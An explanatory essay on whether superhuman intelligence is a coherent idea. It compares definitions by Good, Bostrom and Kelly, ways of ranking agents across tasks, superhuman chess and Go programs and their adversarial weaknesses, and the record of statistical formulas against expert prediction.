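# Is superhuman intelligence a coherent idea, and what does "smarter" mean when people are compared with machines?

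## What it would mean for a machine to be smarter than people

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that would far outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. Most of the interest in the idea comes from warnings by a number of scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies that people could lose control of machines "smarter than humans", perhaps to the point of extinction. Some critics dispute these forecasts. Others object to the phrase "smarter than humans" itself. Some of them argue that intelligence is not one quantity, so it makes no sense to say a machine has more of it than people do. Others argue that computers only sort information and find correlations very quickly, which is not the same as being intelligent. Both objections depend on what "smarter" means, and writers on every side of the debate use the word in more than one way.

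The British mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the earliest definition that is still commonly cited, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought this likely, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The word "all" makes his definition very strict. A machine that was better at physics than every living physicist, but worse than a good host at planning a dinner party, would not meet it if planning a dinner party is an intellectual activity.

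Most writers now use a looser definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes abilities nobody cares about. This definition is vaguer about whom the machine has to beat than Good's, which named the cleverest individual. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best specialist in each field, or everybody working together, and a program could easily surpass the first without surpassing the other two. Bostrom has a separate term, "strong superintelligence", for a machine far beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

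### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to the summary of Bostrom in Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to Leo and Pablo's summary in *Collective superintelligence*. Companies and scientific communities already work this way, at a lower level.

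Quality superintelligence is harder to define. Bostrom used the term for a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. He drew a comparison with other animals, which lack some human talents altogether, such as complex language. A machine might similarly have talents that no person has, and people might find it hard even to guess what they are.

### Two objections

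*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), a *WIRED* essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is the best-known statement of the view that the whole comparison is confused. It lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and sets a "heresy" against each. The first heresy is that intelligence has more than one dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Kelly criticized Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at one end and geniuses towards the other. He invited readers to place eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, in order along such a line, which nobody has the evidence to do. Kelly's example is that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is less intelligent in other ways. A calculator excels only at arithmetic. When a machine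 solves problems that people cannot, Kelly would call it different from people rather than smarter.

Kelly claims in the essay that the comparison has no meaning, but he also forecasts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions and that no single machine will do everything better than people do. He supported the forecast with a comparison to physical work. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut anybody, but no one machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. The forecast may well be right, but anyone who makes it has already said what it would take for a machine to surpass people in everything, so the idea of such a machine cannot be meaningless.

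Kelly makes this forecast because engineers face tradeoffs and cannot optimise every dimension at once. This reasoning works well for comparing two designs with the same resources, but less well for comparing machines with people. To be better than people at chess, a general-purpose program only has to beat every human player, and it might do that even if it loses to a dedicated chess program.

The complaint that machines only process information fast is about how they work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a version of it from image recognition. Programs that label photographs can go badly wrong after changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice. Some researchers concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts and were applying statistical rules by rote. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues responded in 2019 with experiments, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel also report,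 showing that the mistakes came from consistent responses to real features of the data that people cannot see.

On the opposing view, "intelligence" means what a system can do, whatever process lies behind it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. This definition doesn't require neurons or human-like understanding. Kelly himself offered the analogy of flight. Early inventors took their inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with a propeller bolted to a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature. An airliner flies even though it only pushes air about. Similarly, "it only finds correlations" may correctly describe how a program works without settling what the program can do.

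Mechanism still matters on the capability view, because how a program reaches its right answers affects where it will go wrong. A critic can therefore argue that a pattern-finder's good results will not carry over to situations unlike those it learned from. This is a better claim than that a pattern-finder could never count as intelligent, because tests can settle it.

Speed alone is enough for one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A machine that could do a year's worth of human thinking in a morning would have a large advantage in any contest with a deadline, even if each of its thoughts were ordinary. But Kelly pointed out that experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells do, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. So the advantage is greatest where the work is mostly thinking,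 as in mathematics or programming, and smaller where it depends on slow physical processes.

With pencil, paper and unlimited time, a person could carry out each step of any computer program by hand. Since a person could eventually do anything a program can, one could argue that every form of superintelligence is only speed. But as Kelly says in answer to a related argument, computations are equivalent only if time and memory are unlimited, and for real thinkers they never are. Hardly anyone wants to use the word "smarter" in a way that makes speed the only difference between a beginner at chess and a grandmaster, yet the pencil-and-paper standard does this, since with enough centuries the beginner could check every line of play.

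### Three readings of "smarter"

Suppose that a person and two machines sit tests on four tasks, with 100 as the top mark on each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 60 | 55 |

"Smarter" can mean better at one task. Machine A is better than the person at task 1 and worse at task 4, and both statements are coherent. A machine is superhuman at a stated task if it beats the best people at it under stated conditions. Kelly accepted this usage, and his calculator example uses the word this way.

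A stronger relation is dominance. One agent (anything that takes in information and chooses actions) dominates another over a list of tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Machine B dominates the person. Neither Machine A nor the person dominates the other, so neither is smarter in this sense.

The most ambitious reading of "smarter" gives each agent a single number, so that any two can be ranked. The simplest way to get such a number is a weighted average. With equal weights, Machine A scores (95 + 90 + 40 + 20) ÷ 4 = 61.25, which is higher than the person's 50. If tasks 1 and 2 count for 0.1 each and tasks 3 and 4 for 0.4 each, Machine A's score falls to 9.5 + 9 + 16 + 8 = 42.5. The person still scores 50, because someone with the same mark on every task has that average under any weights. If the weight is split equally within each pair of tasks, Machine A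 scores higher than the person only when tasks 1 and 2 together make up more than 32 per cent of the total. The test results are the same throughout, so the ranking depends on someone's opinion of how much each task should count.

Machine B ranks above the person however the tasks are weighted. Its margins are 45, 40, 10 and 5 points, so their weighted average is never below 5. But if a machine trails on even one task, a judge who gives that task enough weight can rank it below the person. Dominance is, in effect, the ranking that all judges agree on, which is why it needs no weights.

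Dominance also depends only on who did better on each task, not on the size of the gaps between marks. Suppose an examiner thinks tasks 1 and 2 were marked too generously at the top, and re-marks every 95 and 90 as 60. Nobody changes places on any task, so Machine B still dominates. But Machine A's average under equal weights falls to 45, below the person's, because an average depends on how large the gaps are.

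Whether a machine dominates a person depends on which tasks are on the list. If we add a fifth task on which Machine B scores 30 and the person 50, Machine B no longer dominates the person. If we instead remove tasks 3 and 4 from the original list, Machine A dominates the person. People have to agree on the list before dominance means anything, but this is easier than agreeing on weights, because two people who value poetry and arithmetic very differently can still agree that both belong on the list. A long enough list, however, will nearly always include something people do better. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but then somebody has to decide how many are too many and whether some matter more than others, which brings back a little of the problem of weights.

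Kelly's objection counts against measuring intelligence on a single scale. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, we can still say that Machine B is ahead of the person in all of them.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the more careful argument against a single scale of intelligence. To build one, somebody would have to sort everything minds do into types of task, weight each type, measure a system on all of them, and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that heavily penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. Each step allows several defensible choices, and no fact picks one out. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

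How abilities are sorted into tasks can change a machine's score even when every task has equal weight. If tasks 3 and 4 are each split into three narrower tasks, and Machine A scores 40 on each part of task 3 and 20 on each part of task 4, its average across the eight tasks is about 45.6, down from 61.25. It is often unclear how finely to divide abilities, such as whether picking out objects in a cluttered room is one ability or several. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a related problem about vision. Seeing takes very complex processing, but it is far from clear that it belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Yet a scale that excludes vision omits a large part of most people's thinking.

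They also object to using people as the standard. People cannot sense electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a list of abilities that omits such feats is biased towards humans. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank all possible minds. It matters less to someone who fears losing a job or a war to a machine, because that person wants to know about the tasks that people care about.

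The argument shows that a precise score is arbitrary, but not that every ranking is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make at least one ranking themselves when they write that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Bostrom made a claim of the same form in 2014, that the best AI systems stood far below people on any reasonable metric of general ability. Neither claim requires one true set of weights, only that all the sensible ones agree. If every sensible judge split at least half of the total weight equally between tasks 1 and 2, and the rest equally between tasks 3 and 4, they would all rank Machine A above the person while disagreeing about the size of its lead. This standard is looser than dominance, and for many purposes it is probably the one people have in mind when they call somebody smarter. It gives no answer when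 sensible judges disagree about the ranking, which will happen often with very uneven machines, the kind whose abilities Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". Like Kelly, they also make a forecast. They expect AI to stay uneven, so they think a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is unlikely.

The dispute about weights reflects an older one about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single real property, which people have in different degrees and machines might have too. On this view, a test measures intelligence as a thermometer measures temperature, and a set of weights is right or wrong depending on how well the resulting score tracks the property. The main evidence for realism is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. Pluralists think "intelligence" is a label for a collection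 of several abilities. The psychologist Howard Gardner, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on, argued in 1983 that people come prepared for some specific intellectual operations and not for others. Kelly is also a pluralist, and compares a mind to a symphony with many instruments.

Some of this can be settled without deciding who is right. If abilities rise and fall together, nearly any way of weighting them will produce nearly the same ranking, but if they don't, a single number hides most of what anyone would want to know. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a linear scale loses a great deal to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. They add that IQ scores go with wider ability in at most one species, humans, so a language model's high score is poor evidence that it has the wider ability. A realist about human intelligence could accept all of this. A pluralist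 can accept Bostrom's definition, because a machine could be far ahead in each of twenty separate abilities that have nothing in common. The pluralist would reject only the single scale running from small animals through people to machines.

### "Super intelligence" in American law

In the United States the choice of words now has practical consequences. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Section 3 of the order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies the new term to exactly the systems that federal law already classed as AI, including programs that recommend films. Trump also gave his science adviser sixty days to propose a new definition. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points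 out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the proposal might never become public. It was due in late November, and the press had reported no new definition by then. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). Some members of Congress want to ban what they call "superintelligence". The two bills described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Reckless breaches of certain provisions would carry up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has become law. If one did, a court might have to decide which fields count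 and how many of them make up "most".

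## Chess and Go programs: superhuman at one game

Board games are the clearest cases of machines surpassing people. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Programs for both games have improved much since then, and hardly anyone denies that they are superhuman at their one task. People still disagree about whether the programs understand the game better than humans do or only calculate faster.

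### How Elo ratings compare players

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. It gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. When d is 400, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the weaker player. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and players who do worse lose them.

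Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. Rating lists based on games between programs put the best current chess engines at roughly 3600. That difference of about 720 points gives the engine an expected score of 0.984 per game. Carlsen at his peak could expect about three draws in a hundred games against it.

This figure is rough, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between people and engines can show how the two scales compare, and top players now rarely play engines in serious games.

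A chess program's rating can depend on whether it plays people or bots. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered a program on Lichess, a website where both play. At blitz (fast chess), it was rated 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played only bots. On a single scale, a player rated 596 points above an opponent should score 97 per cent against them. Both ratings belong to the same program, so they are not on the same scale. Ruoss and colleagues suggested three explanations. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups' ratings. People tend to resign hopeless games, whereas bots play on and sometimes escape. Bots may also punish the program's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

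The size of the engines' lead over people is therefore uncertain, but it is large under any reasonable correction to their ratings. Even if those ratings were 300 points too high, a top engine would score about 92 per cent against Carlsen at his best.

### Is the advantage only in the equipment?

Some critics accept these results but deny that they show superior intelligence. They argue that a chess engine does what a human player does and wins only because it has a faster processor and a larger memory, just as a crane lifts more than a person because it has a stronger motor. In Bostrom's terms, the engine would be superhuman in speed but not in quality. Whether this is right depends on where an engine's strength comes from.

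An engine chooses a move by searching some way ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches, which means estimating who is winning in each. It then works backwards from those estimates, assuming that each side will choose its best option. No computer can search every line to the end of the game, because a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so even two moves by each side can go about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 ways. An engine with perfect evaluation would only have to look one move ahead, while one with no evaluation would have to search to the end of the game.

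The equipment objection applies well to Deep Blue. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that people had largely written by hand. A grandmaster probably judged any single position better, but Deep Blue could examine vastly more of them.

Newer programs learn to evaluate positions from experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program with the same design. Each has a policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which programs played with and without search, and calculated these Elo ratings from the results.

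| | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | With search (400 simulations a move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Going from a single evaluation to 400 search simulations raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. That is between eight and nine doublings of the work, so the average gain per doubling was about 80 points for AlphaZero and 65 for Leela. Part of the gain comes from using both networks together, however, and each extra doubling usually adds less than the one before.

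But evaluation can replace much of the search. Leela's value network, looking one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with its full search, though Leela's network is larger and does more arithmetic on each position. How an engine uses its time matters too. In the same tournament, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, played in two versions. One spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, and the other spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position. The second finished 224 points higher, enough to score 78 per cent against the first, probably because it could drop bad moves early and spend longer on the good ones. Both versions had about the same total time, so the equipment objection can't explain the gap.

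The program with the two Lichess ratings is a more direct test because Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind built it to play without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a neural network to predict these estimates. The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies. It played blitz at grandmaster level against people and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memory cannot explain this, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

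In completely won positions, the network sometimes chose a different winning plan on each move and never finished the game. The researchers gave it a little help by having Stockfish step in when its five best moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win. Stockfish then checked this and picked the move. In the tournament, the network finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Its play therefore shows that strong chess is possible without search, but not that superhuman chess is.

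A defender of the equipment objection can reply that the speed was used earlier. Stockfish's estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of computing on one processor, and the network is a compressed record of that work. This is true, but a grandmaster's quick judgement also comes from years of calculation and practice. If the stored results of past thinking count as equipment, then a grandmaster also beats a beginner through better equipment, and the objection is no longer specific to machines.

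The objection fits the Go program KataGo even less well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe KataGo without search as comparable to one of the hundred best players in Europe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it becomes superhuman when it examines about 64 positions per move. A professional could plausibly look at that many in several minutes. KataGo does an enormous amount of arithmetic on each position, but so does a human brain at a glance. At this level, KataGo is ahead mostly because it judges positions better, which is closer to what Bostrom meant by quality than to speed.

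### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program that judges positions better than people do ought to contain knowledge of the game that they lack, though much of what it contains is familiar. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero's network during training, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that people lack and tried to teach some of it to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles.

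Their method treats a concept as a pattern of activity inside the network. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had rejected, and looked for simple patterns that were consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred line. This produced many candidates, some of them well known or useful in only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about positions involving the concept. They trained it on a few examples and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder, keeping only concepts they could reconstruct better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

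Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. One grandmaster went from 0 to 5 out of 12. The others went from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

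In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a small weakness near Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players know the idea of provoking a weakness, but a grandmaster who studied this group of puzzles described AlphaZero's way of combining such ideas as useful though "not natural".

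Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and the evidence is too weak to show more than that. The study had four participants, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without a lesson. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though the researchers think players at this level already do that.

Even if the improvement is real, it was measured only on concepts that a neural network had already been able to learn. That test may have removed the ideas that people would find hardest. Another study suggests that there is plenty of harder material. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy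 in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

Defenders of the equipment objection sometimes add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time, so no machine could have a kind of understanding that people lack. The grandmasters' progress gives this some support. But following an idea is much easier than finding it. Many students can check a proof they would never have discovered, without being as good at mathematics as the person who discovered it. Even after their lesson, the four grandmasters, who are among the best chess players in the world, missed about half of the moves AlphaZero had found.

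### How weak opponents beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, could lose nearly every game to an opponent that plays Go badly. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker made only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games.

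The attacker wins by steering the game towards a type of large formation that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until just before the game turns against it. Human players have no trouble with such positions, and even amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other players have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

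More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, more than 2,000 times as many as in the main test. Searching that many takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If hardware were all that mattered, this much extra search should have helped far more. The fault is in how KataGo evaluates positions, and a program that misjudges a type of position will repeat the mistake in many of the lines it searches.

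KataGo's developer began adding examples of the dangerous positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then tested three more thorough repairs, starting with later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more of the dangerous positions. A new attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the version of May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. A different attacker found an unrelated weakness in the version of December 2023.

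In the second repair, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but the original kind of attack still worked. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

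None of the three repairs made KataGo safe from attack, though some made it harder to beat when it searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this sort could make successful attacks impractical. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions would resist attack.

### Average and worst-case performance

An Elo rating is a kind of average over the opponents a program usually meets, so KataGo's rating can be extremely high even if its worst-case performance, its score against the opponent best suited to beating it, is terrible. Suppose that KataGo wins every game against ordinary players but only 3 per cent of its games against trained attackers, and that one opponent in a thousand is an attacker. Its average score is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.03, or about 0.999, so its rating would barely change. If every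 opponent were an attacker, its score would be 0.03.

No set of Elo ratings could describe all of these results. The attacker's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would make it the best Go player in the world. But amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs. The results run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single scale can rank the players. The problem that Kelly and others see in ranking whole minds can therefore arise within one board game.

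Dominance doesn't establish the ranking either. If each opponent counts as a separate task, KataGo doesn't dominate an amateur, because it does better than the amateur against every ordinary opponent but worse against the attacker. KataGo is still superhuman at Go under ordinary conditions, which include opponents not knowing its weakness. Average performance matters most to a hobbyist who wants a practice partner, but the worst case matters more when someone who wants the machine to fail can study it and choose how to attack.

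One reply is that people have systematic blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They look unequal even to someone who has measured them, yet nobody concludes that people cannot really see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every intelligent system has blind spots, and that a surprising error does not by itself show a lack of intelligence. This is a good answer to the claim that KataGo never really played Go well.

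People and KataGo still differ in how they recover. A person who knows about the illusion can use a ruler, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice Go player can easily be told how to defend against the original attack. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to slight variations on them. But nobody has tested people as harshly. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. A grandmaster who faced the same opponent hundreds of thousands of times, and forgot each game afterwards, might well turn out to have a habit that the opponent could exploit too.

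Optical illusions are also a slightly unfair comparison, because they have little to do with what experts are expert in. The AlphaZero puzzles are a closer match, because they show that people have blind spots within chess too, and it took a stronger player, AlphaZero, to find them. The puzzles came from a search for ideas that are common in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones, and one of the world's best players got all of their first twelve puzzles wrong.

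## Statistical formulas that predict better than experts

Simple methods that only add up a few facts have outperformed experts, and did so before electronic computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which Illinois prisoners would reoffend after release on parole. He checked 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

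The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such results into a general claim in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical when an expert weighs the evidence in their head, and statistical when it comes from a formula or table. Statistical prediction is a pure case of a machine that "only finds correlations", because it relies on how often certain facts went with certain outcomes in the past and includes no explanation of why.

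### How often formulas win

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Meehl had first judged that the experts won one of these studies, but the 1996 paper counts it as a tie. In one early comparison, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades. They had each student's aptitude score and school record, several other tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

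William Grove later led a much larger review, published in full with colleagues in 2000, of 136 studies on subjects including medical diagnosis, job success, violence and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Recht gives almost the same shares for the full version (46, 6 and 48 per cent). The eight studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and never had less.

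This is strong evidence that formulas beat the professionals who usually make such predictions. Superhuman formulas would have to beat the best forecasters, and the evidence for that is weaker, because the review used the typical gap in each study and some of the judges had no experience. But experience and training made little difference to the results, so there is little sign of a group of expert forecasters who would have done far better.

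### Why formulas win

A formula can often predict well enough even when the weight it gives each fact is crude, as Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students in psychology, using each student's entrance examination score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with weights fitted to the data reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

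The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, all of them good enough to be admitted, which makes it harder to detect the value of any judgement about applicants. The best correlation, 0.48 for the equal-weights formula, is also modest. Its square is 0.23, so the formula accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings and could often be wrong about a student, even though it predicted better than the committee.

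Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula to outperform equal weights. With enough data they usually do, and Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights performed best overall.

People still have to choose the facts, and experts seem to be good at this, but they have difficulty combining them. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

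Experts also fail to treat similar cases alike. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality test results. For each psychologist, he built a formula to predict that psychologist's diagnoses, right or wrong. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. This is probably because each formula kept the psychologist's usual way of weighing the evidence but removed the variation caused by tiredness, mood or irrelevant details.

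Recht argues that the contest favours formulas from the start, because the studies score predictions by their average success. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and seven of them will reoffend. Anyone who has only the records does best by predicting that all ten will reoffend, which gets seven right. A judge who guesses which three won't can expect 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8 correct answers.

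The same is true when predictions are probabilities. If a fraction q of people with a given record reoffend, and the penalty for predicting a probability p is the square of the error, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q. So the best prediction for each person is the rate among people with the same record, which a statistical table gives. Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition", if the future resembles the past.

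His argument shows that the best possible method is a statistical rule. It doesn't show that a particular rule beats a particular expert, since a rule can be badly made and an expert could in principle learn the same rates from experience. Only the studies could establish how far experts fall short, which is the surprising part of Meehl's finding.

Speed plays almost no part in these results. A clerk could have applied Burgess's method with a pencil in a few minutes, and so could the psychiatrists whose predictions Grove and Meehl judge worse. A person who follows the formula will predict exactly as well as it does, and better than a person who relies on judgement. That makes it odd to call Burgess's checklist smarter than a psychiatrist, even though the claim that it predicts better is clear.

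### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a person predicting better than a formula. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home. The table has no entry for broken legs, so it still gives a 90 per cent chance that he goes.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but replied that somebody should count how often they are right when they overrule the table. Over 100 Fridays, the table is right 90 times if it always predicts the cinema. A friend who overrules it only for two broken legs raises the total to 92. A friend who overrules it on 20 Fridays because something feels different, and is right on 6 of them, corrects 6 errors and adds 14, so the total falls to 82. Overruling yes-or-no predictions helps only if the person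 is right in more than half of those cases. Exceptions as clear as a broken leg are rare, and experts who feel free to make exceptions probably make too many.

Formulas go out of date, though, when the whole population changes. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. A formula applied to people unlike those it came from still produces numbers that look just as precise. An expert may not notice the change either, but has other sources of information. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and evidence that can be recorded in a standard form. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

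### Patterns that specialists cannot see

In Burgess's method people chose the facts, but neural networks that learn from images can find useful patterns themselves. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had no known way to do. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it rated the man's as more likely to be male about 97 per cent of the time. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays, scoring between 91 and 99 per cent on the same kind of test. The networks still did well on images that the researchers had filtered until experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

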